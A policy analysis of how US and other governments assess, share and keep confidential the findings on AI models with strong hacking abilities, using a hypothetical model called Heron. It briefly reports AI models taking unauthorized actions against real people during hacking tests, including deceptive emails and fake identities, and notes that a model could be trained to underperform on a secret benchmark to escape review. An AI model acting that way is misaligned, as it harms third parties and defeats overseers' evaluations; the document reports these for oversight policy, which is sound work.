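Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), created a second American route for models with strong hacking abilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up, in consultation with NIST and White House officials.

They first had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. The agencies share such assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Alder could therefore learn that Heron is a covered model without learning which tasks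 Heron completed or how close it was to the threshold.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, Alder could take three steps:

1. Alder asks the government whether Heron, which may still be in development, counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, Alder gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release Heron to "other trusted partners".
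3. Alder and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer. A trusted partner, such as a bank or a software maker, would get Heron after the government but before most customers, and could use the time to look for flaws in its own systems.

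The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Cybersecurity rules are meant to keep out thieves, and insider-risk rules to stop or catch officials who abuse their access. Limits on use could prevent an agency that received Heron for testing from using it against a foreign target, and nondisclosure rules limit what officials may tell others. The order leaves the details to the framework, which the administration has not published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework restricts staff access and requires detailed logs.

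Alder could not enforce any of this through the order alone, because under a standard clause the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government or its employees. If an official leaked Heron's elicitation methods, Alder would have to rely on a contract or another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act.

The order also covers only cyber abilities. If Heron were average at hacking but unusually good at helping people make germ weapons, it would not become a covered frontier model, and Alder would deal with CAISI under its separate agreement.

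#### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 may not be interpreted as creating mandatory licensing. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 raised doubts about this while the agencies were still designing the framework. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

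The Center for American Progress, a liberal research and advocacy organization, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It notes that two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen it.

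OpenAI was still free to say publicly that the government had asked for the delay. Without that explanation, outsiders would have had to guess why the company had changed its plans. The explanation also gave them a hint of the government's assessment, since officials would have had less reason to restrict a model they thought was harmless.

The GPT-5.6 episode also showed that the timetable was incomplete. Tech Policy Press pointed out that nobody had defined when the 30-day period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. An open-ended review would lengthen the time that officials know about a model before the public does, which would increase the chance of a leak.

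Critics writing for the Federation of American Scientists object that the same officials set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch their mistakes. They also note that "trusted partner" has no established criteria. They suggest that federally funded research centers, which work for the government but are separate from the agencies, assess the standards. A few more people would then know the threshold, but this seems worthwhile because a badly chosen threshold could make every later decision wrong.

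### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. Some include a promise to inform governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, including whether the company firmly commits to sharing specified information with other companies and governments.

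| Company | What its framework offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needs more than the company's second-level safeguards, and to share worrying abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with bodies such as AI safety institutes | 90% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | To share threat information with industry partners and more detailed information with the Emirati government | 90% |
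| Amazon | To share threat information with other developers and government agencies | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | A list of the types of information it would share, with vague recipients such as "appropriate government authorities" | 50% |
| OpenAI | To work with governments and industry bodies, without specifying what it would share | 10% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. Most of the weak frameworks used phrases such as "may" or "aim to", or treated outsiders only as advisers. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording throughout the frameworks, including on serious decisions such as whether to pause development.

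Even the strongest promises leave the company a lot of discretion. Anthropic chooses which part of the government is "relevant", and whether it must notify anyone depends on its own judgment of the model. It could keep its promise by sending one sentence that gives the main finding without the evidence. Officials would find this harder to evaluate than any other part of the assessment, and it would also be the easiest part to leak.

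The scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that what they do may differ. OpenAI scored 10%, although it had already given UK AISI models without safeguards. Anthropic scored 90% but reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI nine months later. This did not obviously break Anthropic's promise, because it had promised to share certain findings, not to let the institute test every model.

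Companies also have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to "consider" informing the government is much harder to fine than one that promises to do so within two days.

### Sharing between governments

Heron would also be dangerous outside the United States, since a hospital in Australia may run the same software as one in Ohio. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models (UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information about the abilities of advanced models (UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*). Members of a larger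 international network of institutes have committed to sharing results "as appropriate".

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for an AI safety institute to decide what to share with other institutes. If sharing something would be useful, the institute should ask whether it contains a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share it with the whole network of institutes. If either is yes, it should hold the information back for now, though it might still share it with a particular ally. If an answer is unclear and neither is yes, it should decide case by case.

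Thurnherr would have institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents with the network by default. Institutes would decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods, because criminals could use the same techniques to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. They would also decide case by case whether to share pre-release test results after the model is released. Before the release, they would not normally give the network those results or access to the model.

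For Heron, this would keep the main finding within the United States and perhaps Britain until Alder had released the model. There is some reason for this caution, because a leak becomes more likely as more people know. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the finding in a year, the chance that at least one of 50 people leaks it within six months is about 2.5%. If CAISI also told ten foreign institutes and 20 people at each learned of it, the chance would rise to about 12%.

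A leak could also lead companies to cut off the institutes' access to their models. Alder might stop giving CAISI early versions of its models if its secrets appeared in a foreign newspaper, and CAISI could not compel it to continue. Thurnherr treats this loss of trust as one of the two main risks of sharing. The risk is easy to imagine because UK AISI reportedly does not have Mythos 5.1.

But other countries would need the warning most in the weeks before release, when they could still repair software before criminals got hold of Heron. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad, and dividing them would help. For example, CAISI could warn other governments to speed up repairs of a certain kind of software, without naming the model or giving its scores. Such a warning would contain little information that belongs to Alder, and leaking it would do less harm than leaking the full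 results.

It is unclear whether American rules would allow even this for a covered frontier model. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the framework, but the question is fair. The order alone does not make clear whether UK AISI could count as a trusted partner or whether the nondisclosure rules would exclude it.

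### Urgent warnings

These arrangements mostly assume there is time for tests, feedback and a decision about release. But a developer might discover overnight that a model in training has a much more dangerous ability than anyone expected. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests adapting an American system, CRITIC (Critical Information Communications), to warn of such discoveries.

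The US government set up CRITIC in 1959 to carry news of urgent threats to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it to its final recipients. The NSA's automated system delivered it to all of them at once, ahead of less urgent messages. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a practice message in under ten minutes.

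Hastings-Woodhouse designed her version for a hypothetical project in which the American government builds human-level AI itself. Contractors and officials could both write a warning. The NSA might then deliver it to the president and the teams responsible for the project, and regular drills would prepare everyone for a real warning. She also wants developers to report an ability well before it reaches the level that would require them to stop work.

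The fixed list of recipients would help protect confidentiality. An engineer who finds something alarming would not have to decide whom to call, and officials would have less reason to forward the message informally. But every recipient would still know the main finding, which is easy to repeat.

Early reporting would also produce false alarms. A first result may come from a broken test or a misread log, and a president who received a short, frightening message might act on it before anyone had checked. The warning would need to state how uncertain the result was. People who repeated the hurried first assessment of the strikes on Iran tended to leave out its uncertainty. The sender would also need a quick way to correct the warning.

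Private companies would need a different arrangement from the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Few of Alder's engineers would have clearances or access to the government's secure networks, so Alder would probably have to reach a duty officer at CAISI or the NSA, who would write the message. Both sides would have to agree in advance on which abilities justify a call. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be far too long if someone were in the middle of stealing Heron.

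Fast delivery would matter much less for an ordinary assessment. If CAISI needed three weeks to establish that Heron can break into company networks, delivering the result in ten minutes instead of a day would change little. The president also can't repair the nine software flaws that Heron found, and Alder would still have to send them to the clearinghouse created by the executive order.

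## Which safeguards limit what can leak?

AI companies and governments mostly promise each other confidentiality in general terms, such as the "appropriate" requirements in Executive Order 14409. Whether the Heron assessment stays confidential depends more on practical choices, such as how many versions exist and where people can read them. Each safeguard helps prevent some kinds of leaks, and most make the assessment harder to use, but none does much to stop an official from reading the headline finding and repeating it over the phone.

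### Splitting the report

Alder, Heron's developer, and the agencies that test the model could divide the assessment into three documents.

| Document | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The headline finding with its uncertainty, the total scores, a harmless sample task, and a note of what Alder left out | Anyone, once Heron is on sale; hospitals, banks and similar organizations before that |
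| Restricted version | Scores by type of task, Alder's elicitation methods, and the weaknesses in Heron's safeguards in general terms | Testers and analysts at CAISI and the NSA |
| Classified annex | Heron's score on the NSA's benchmark, and anything the NSA found by testing Heron on government systems | Cleared officials, and cleared Alder staff who need it |

The annex would be short, because the government can classify only information it has some claim to. Some material should stay out of all three documents. Each software maker needs details only of the flaws in its own products. The exact wording that gets past Heron's safeguards can go to Alder's engineers and the government tester who checks the repairs. The private test items stay with the people who run the tests.

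A thief who stole the restricted version would get no attack code. An official who had read just the summary could leak only what Alder already planned to publish, though he could leak it early.

Somebody has to write and check all these versions, and they can become inconsistent. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version. Its best estimate there was slightly less than a doubling, and it suspected that even this was too high, but it still thought a speed-up of more than double was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff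 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty, as newspapers often did when they reported leaked assessments.

#### Rules for leaving things out

STREAM, the checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. STREAM does not deduct points for missing hazardous details if the company states that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for the missing part. A company can also black out most of a sample question, as long as readers can still tell how hard it is. In STREAM's example, the redactions hide the pathogen and the steps of the procedure, but labels give the approximate length of the hidden text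 and a note describes the question as about average difficulty for the test.

The arrangement is only as reliable as the party that vouches for the hidden part. STREAM also measures how fully a company describes its tests, so a company could score well by honestly describing a badly designed test.

Companies leave out harmless details too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included useful details that the others lacked. If one company could safely publish a detail, the others probably could have published the equivalent.

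AI developers have drawn up their own rules through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the contents of biological evaluations into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and a closer analysis of the results. The private tier covers training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. This information goes only to people who need it for a decision. A company can share details of a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

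Many of the Forum's experts wanted companies to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement, so the detailed methods went into the middle tier. A company might still publish how many hours its testers spent on elicitation, or that they gave the model access to tools.

Eight of the Forum's categories, including the main findings and the names of the models, can move to a different tier depending on the results. This is sensible for any single report, but it can reveal a finding. If companies publish detailed results when a model is harmless and only an overall risk level otherwise, readers can infer from a short report that the testers found something. A company could avoid this by deciding what to publish before testing and publishing the same amount whatever the results.

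#### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers to Science and Nature on how they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The government would set up a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

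The plan collapsed within four months. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and officials could not build one quickly. Fouchier said that more than 100 organizations, with perhaps 1,000 experts among them, would need the details. If each of 1,000 experts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%. The law was also an obstacle. American export controls exempt openly published research but can require a license to send unpublished details abroad, and anyone could have used FOIA to request copies in government files. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta that September.

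In February 2012, the World Health Organization gathered experts in Geneva, who favored publishing the full papers after a delay over publishing redacted versions. At the end of March, the advisory board reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

The lack of a workable system was only one reason for the reversal. The board had also seen revised papers, in which Fouchier made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Early press coverage had given many people the opposite impression.

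Heron's most dangerous details would be easier to contain than the flu mutations, because usually only a program's maker needs to know about a flaw before it is fixed, and the secrecy can end afterwards. Flu laboratories in many countries wanted the same short list of mutations, which would have stayed sensitive for years. Alder's elicitation methods are closer to the flu case, because testers at many companies and institutes could use them. Officials in 2011 also had to invent a distribution system while the papers awaited publication. An agency would have a better chance of making one work if it agreed, before any alarming result came in, on who would read each version.

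### Fewer copies

A government can also let people read a document without giving them a copy. American law required about 15,000 sites that handled dangerous chemicals to describe their worst possible accident and estimate how many people it could affect. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to publish these scenarios online, but the FBI and others objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest target. In August 1999 Congress stopped the release and exempted the scenarios from FOIA while officials weighed the risks.

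Under the rules that followed in 2000, the government opened at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show identification and may take notes but not make photocopies. Each person can read the scenarios for sites near their home or work, plus those for ten other sites a month, a rate at which reading all 15,000 would take 125 years.

The limit protects the collection much better than it protects any single scenario. Someone who already has a target in mind can read about it on the first visit, while someone looking for the best target in the country would need a great deal of help. The limit did not keep the overall finding secret, and by the end of 2001 newspapers were reporting from the agency's data that an accident at any of 123 plants could endanger more than a million people.

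CAISI could set up a similar room for the restricted version of the Heron assessment, with computers that cannot print or send files. This would prevent most accidental exposures, since nobody could save the document in the wrong folder, and hackers would have fewer places to steal it from. But analysts might have to travel to read it and would find it hard to check Alder's calculations from handwritten notes. Exceptions would also weaken the system. Some officials said they had received copies of FERC's grid slides.

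Government testers could instead work at Alder's offices and leave everything there. This would keep copies out of government files, which a FOIA request or a breach could expose. But if the testers ran their private tasks on Alder's computers, Alder could see the tasks and train its next model on them.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. In principle, Alder could put Heron into one and CAISI could put in its private tasks, and neither would see what the other had supplied. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works. Applied to Heron, the steps would be:

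1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize its digital signature.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a "hash" of the software inside, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. Alder and CAISI each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
4. If it matches, Alder sends in Heron and CAISI sends in the tasks, both encrypted.
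5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

Both sides also have to trust the code that runs the test, because a hidden instruction could send the tasks to Alder. Yet Alder may want to keep part of its code secret. Trask and colleagues would let each side redact passages of its code if the enclave checks that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

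In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested secure enclaves in an early trial with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI (OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). There was little to protect, because the trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that also binds the result to the model's fingerprint, so that customers could later check that they were using the version the auditors had tested. The prototype worked, but its enclave ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that usually run AI models, and had room only for a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip.

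Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The figure of 21.7 times in Schnabl and colleagues' introduction is, by their own prices, the gap between ordinary processors without an enclave and the graphics chip. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Understating a model's ability is a serious problem when testing whether it is dangerous. Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could cut the extra cost to about five times.

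Trask and colleagues used such a chip for the first test to combine one organization's secret advanced model with another's secret questions. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve that no model had processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own questions. Citing Nvidia, the chip's maker, Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

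According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's inner workings, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. The secrecy of the questions and answers depends partly on trusting Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the signature. Some of Google's code also remained hidden without passing the approved-list check, because rewriting it would have been too much work. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses, and AVERI knowingly accepted the hidden code.

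NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, so CAISI may eventually use enclaves. Enclaves would suit lists of questions better than Heron's hacking tests, because those tests require the model to run commands on a realistic network, which would also have to fit inside the enclave. Even if only CAISI saw the answers, it would have to tell Alder how Heron's safeguards had failed before Alder could repair them.

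An enclave protects well against theft and accidental exposure while the test is running, but whoever reads the result can still leak it.

### Tracing a leaked copy

The other approach is to make leakers easier to catch. An access log records who opened, printed or copied a file. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed The Intercept a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. The government saw a creased copy, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. Logs showed six people had printed it, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The pages The Intercept published also carried faint yellow dots, which many color printers add to record the date and the machine's serial number. A judge sentenced Winner to more than five years in prison.

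An agency can also deliberately word each copy differently. If a document has six places where either of two wordings would do, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible versions, enough to give each of 50 readers a unique one. If a newspaper quotes enough of those passages, the agency can tell which copy they came from.

A careful reporter can defeat the marks by paraphrasing, and two readers who compare their copies will notice the differences. The marks are also useless when an official describes the finding aloud. An agency could instead change the facts, telling one official that Heron completed 31 tasks and another that it completed 30. A published number would then show which official leaked it, but the agency would have misled its own officials about the model.

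Logs are still worth keeping because they help after a breach. After the 2024 break-in, CISA could not rule out theft, partly because its system had recorded too little. But logs can also discourage honest people from opening files. An analyst who knows that investigators may later question everyone who opened the Heron assessment has a reason not to open it unless he must, even when his view would be useful.

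### Rules for passing information on

Many people who spread a confidential warning do not mean to leak it. They just don't know how far it may go. Cybersecurity teams deal with this through the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a document or announces at the start of a conversation. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the current version, which dates from 2022:

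- Red information is only for the individuals who receive it.
- Amber information with the addition "strict" may go to others in the recipient's organization who need it.
- Plain amber information may also go to the organization's clients, if they need it to protect themselves.
- Green information may circulate in the recipient's professional community, but not in public.
- Clear information may go to anyone.

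Tricks that defeat Heron's safeguards would be labelled red, and a report to a software maker about a flaw in its product would be labelled amber with "strict". A security company that received a plain amber warning about Heron could pass it on to the hospitals it protects. Anyone who wants to share something more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender first.

The labels cost almost nothing, and they cover speech as well as documents. But they have no legal force. They do not override FOIA, and a person who ignores one mainly risks receiving no more warnings. The sender can also choose the wrong label. If CAISI labeled everything red, a hospital's head of security could not tell the technicians what to repair.

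### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside an AI company as embedded assessors, with access similar to that of staff and an agreed scope. The evidence can stay on the company's systems while the assessors publish their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first of these arrangements, with METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR's employees need Anthropic's permission to be there.

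Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In November, OpenAI announced similar terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

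METR soon used its right to disclose redactions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a different subject from hacking or weapons. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

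Readers therefore learned the main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and how little of the evidence they could see. Readers of a leaked assessment usually learn less. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to accept METR's judgment on the evidence they would most have wanted to judge for themselves.

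In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged that the five redactions in the public version of an Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6 did not greatly reduce what the public could understand. METR had seen the full text.

Embedded assessors also increase the number of people and organizations that know a company's secrets. METR, for example, now knows some of Anthropic's and some of OpenAI's. It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) called the incidents near-misses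 and spent more on security.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic to show the committee what it had removed from METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, but said the material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. A few members could have checked that claim by reading the report under supervision without taking a copy away, as Americans do with the chemical-accident scenarios, but White's letter did not offer this.

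## Should governments publish what they find?

When METR examined Anthropic, the company decided how much of the evidence the public could read. When a government agency runs the tests, officials decide, and in 2026 American officials became more secretive. Arguments about this secrecy often mix up test findings on a particular model, the rules for reviewing models before release, and the names of the organizations that get models early. Publishing the attack code that Heron wrote would plainly be dangerous, but it is much less obvious how publishing the government's review rules would do harm.

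### The reported halt at CAISI

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

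The newspaper linked the pause to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It also described a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Either could explain the pause. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

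By 23 July CAISI was publishing again, at least about a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares that model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, with others on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. The two institutes published success rates with margins of error in the same field that the government's classified benchmark covers. Either the pause never applied to this kind of report or officials had relaxed it.

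The Kimi K3 assessment is weak evidence of how CAISI treats American models. NIST has not announced a testing agreement with Moonshot, so CAISI had no early access to lose by publishing. The administration also has political reasons to draw attention to the risks of Chinese products. It is unclear whether CAISI is still under orders to keep quiet about American models.

UK AISI did publish findings about American models that summer. It disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during hacking tests in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. UK AISI explained that the 19 actions came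 from a few connected behaviors, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, and it gave readers the context they needed to interpret the number. But it concerned something that went wrong during testing. UK AISI might be more cautious about publishing a finding that a model is unusually good at, say, designing pathogens.

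### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework for reviewing models before release was complete. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models were classified but the framework itself was not. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the executive order does not require publication. Companies in the process would get the details, but other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at them.

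Accounts of who has seen the framework differ a little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended a White House meeting about it on 4 August. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be true if the meeting had several parts.

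The outline reached reporters within days anyway. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those outsiders cannot download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. But Nolan's source said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would review versions as close as possible to the ones companies plan to release.

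Reporters were working from other people's descriptions, so they could not settle even basic questions. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. It seemed to Nolan that this meant the developer's own staff, who often use new models at work before anyone else can. Alder would then have to stop its engineers from using Heron for a month, whereas they could keep using it if the rule covered only government employees. Anyone with the text could probably have told which reading was right.

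In September more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to the consumer group Public Citizen. As of 10 September, the White House had not published it (CBS News, 2026).

### The lawsuit

The longest public argument for releasing the framework is a court filing of 1 September, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The nonprofit had asked four agencies under FOIA on 7 August for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse created by the executive order, but not for test results on any model. It argued that the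 order classifies only the benchmarking process, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded within two weeks of the lawsuit with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

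The nonprofit then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, withheld every record it had found. There were 30 of them, with 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal:

| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
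|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; privileged internal discussions |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged internal discussions |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners who could have a model early, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 Act; confidential commercial information |

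The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer, had told Marcus that she expected to agree on a schedule for producing records. If the agreement covered only the schedule, the government could have withheld every record without breaking it, as long as it responded on time.

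The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, because the national security exemption covers only classified records. A senior official may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which the rules allow, or a few passages, such as the threshold, may have been classified all along. In the second case, FOIA would have required the government to release whatever it could reasonably separate from those passages, but the government claimed in its letter that it could not separate anything.

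The 2015 Act also fits the framework poorly, because it protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and the government wrote the framework itself. The government has a better case for protecting the messages about partners, because it says it took the names from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

Even the list of withheld records gives the date of the earliest message about partners, 25 June, which was the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before the date on the framework meant to govern those approvals.

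FOIA is slow compared with a 30-day review. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process simple ones. Protect Democracy waited 84 days to be refused, even though it sued. If someone had filed a request about Heron on the day Alder gave it to the government, the answer would probably have come after Heron went on sale.

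### Would publication help attackers?

In August, Forlini could not establish whether the administration wanted secrecy for security reasons or because it did not want outside advice. But there are good security reasons to keep at least parts of the system secret, starting with the benchmark.

If the NSA published its test tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, so that it stayed below the threshold and escaped review while still being dangerous. Foreign intelligence services could also study the tasks to learn which kinds of attack the NSA does not test for. If the NSA published the threshold, criminals could look for the most capable model below it.

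These reasons for hiding the tasks and the threshold apply much less well to the results. The American and British institutes published o1's success rates without the private test items, and nobody could have trained a model on those percentages. The reasons also do not apply to questions about how officials chose the threshold, who checked it and how often they revise it. Hiding the threshold also means that only people with clearances can notice if it is badly chosen.

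A supporter of secrecy could reply that even a headline finding helps an enemy by revealing that Heron is worth stealing. Before Heron's release, this is a strong argument for waiting to publish. The argument is weaker after release because anyone can then test Heron, though government testers may have found abilities that the safeguards hide from customers.

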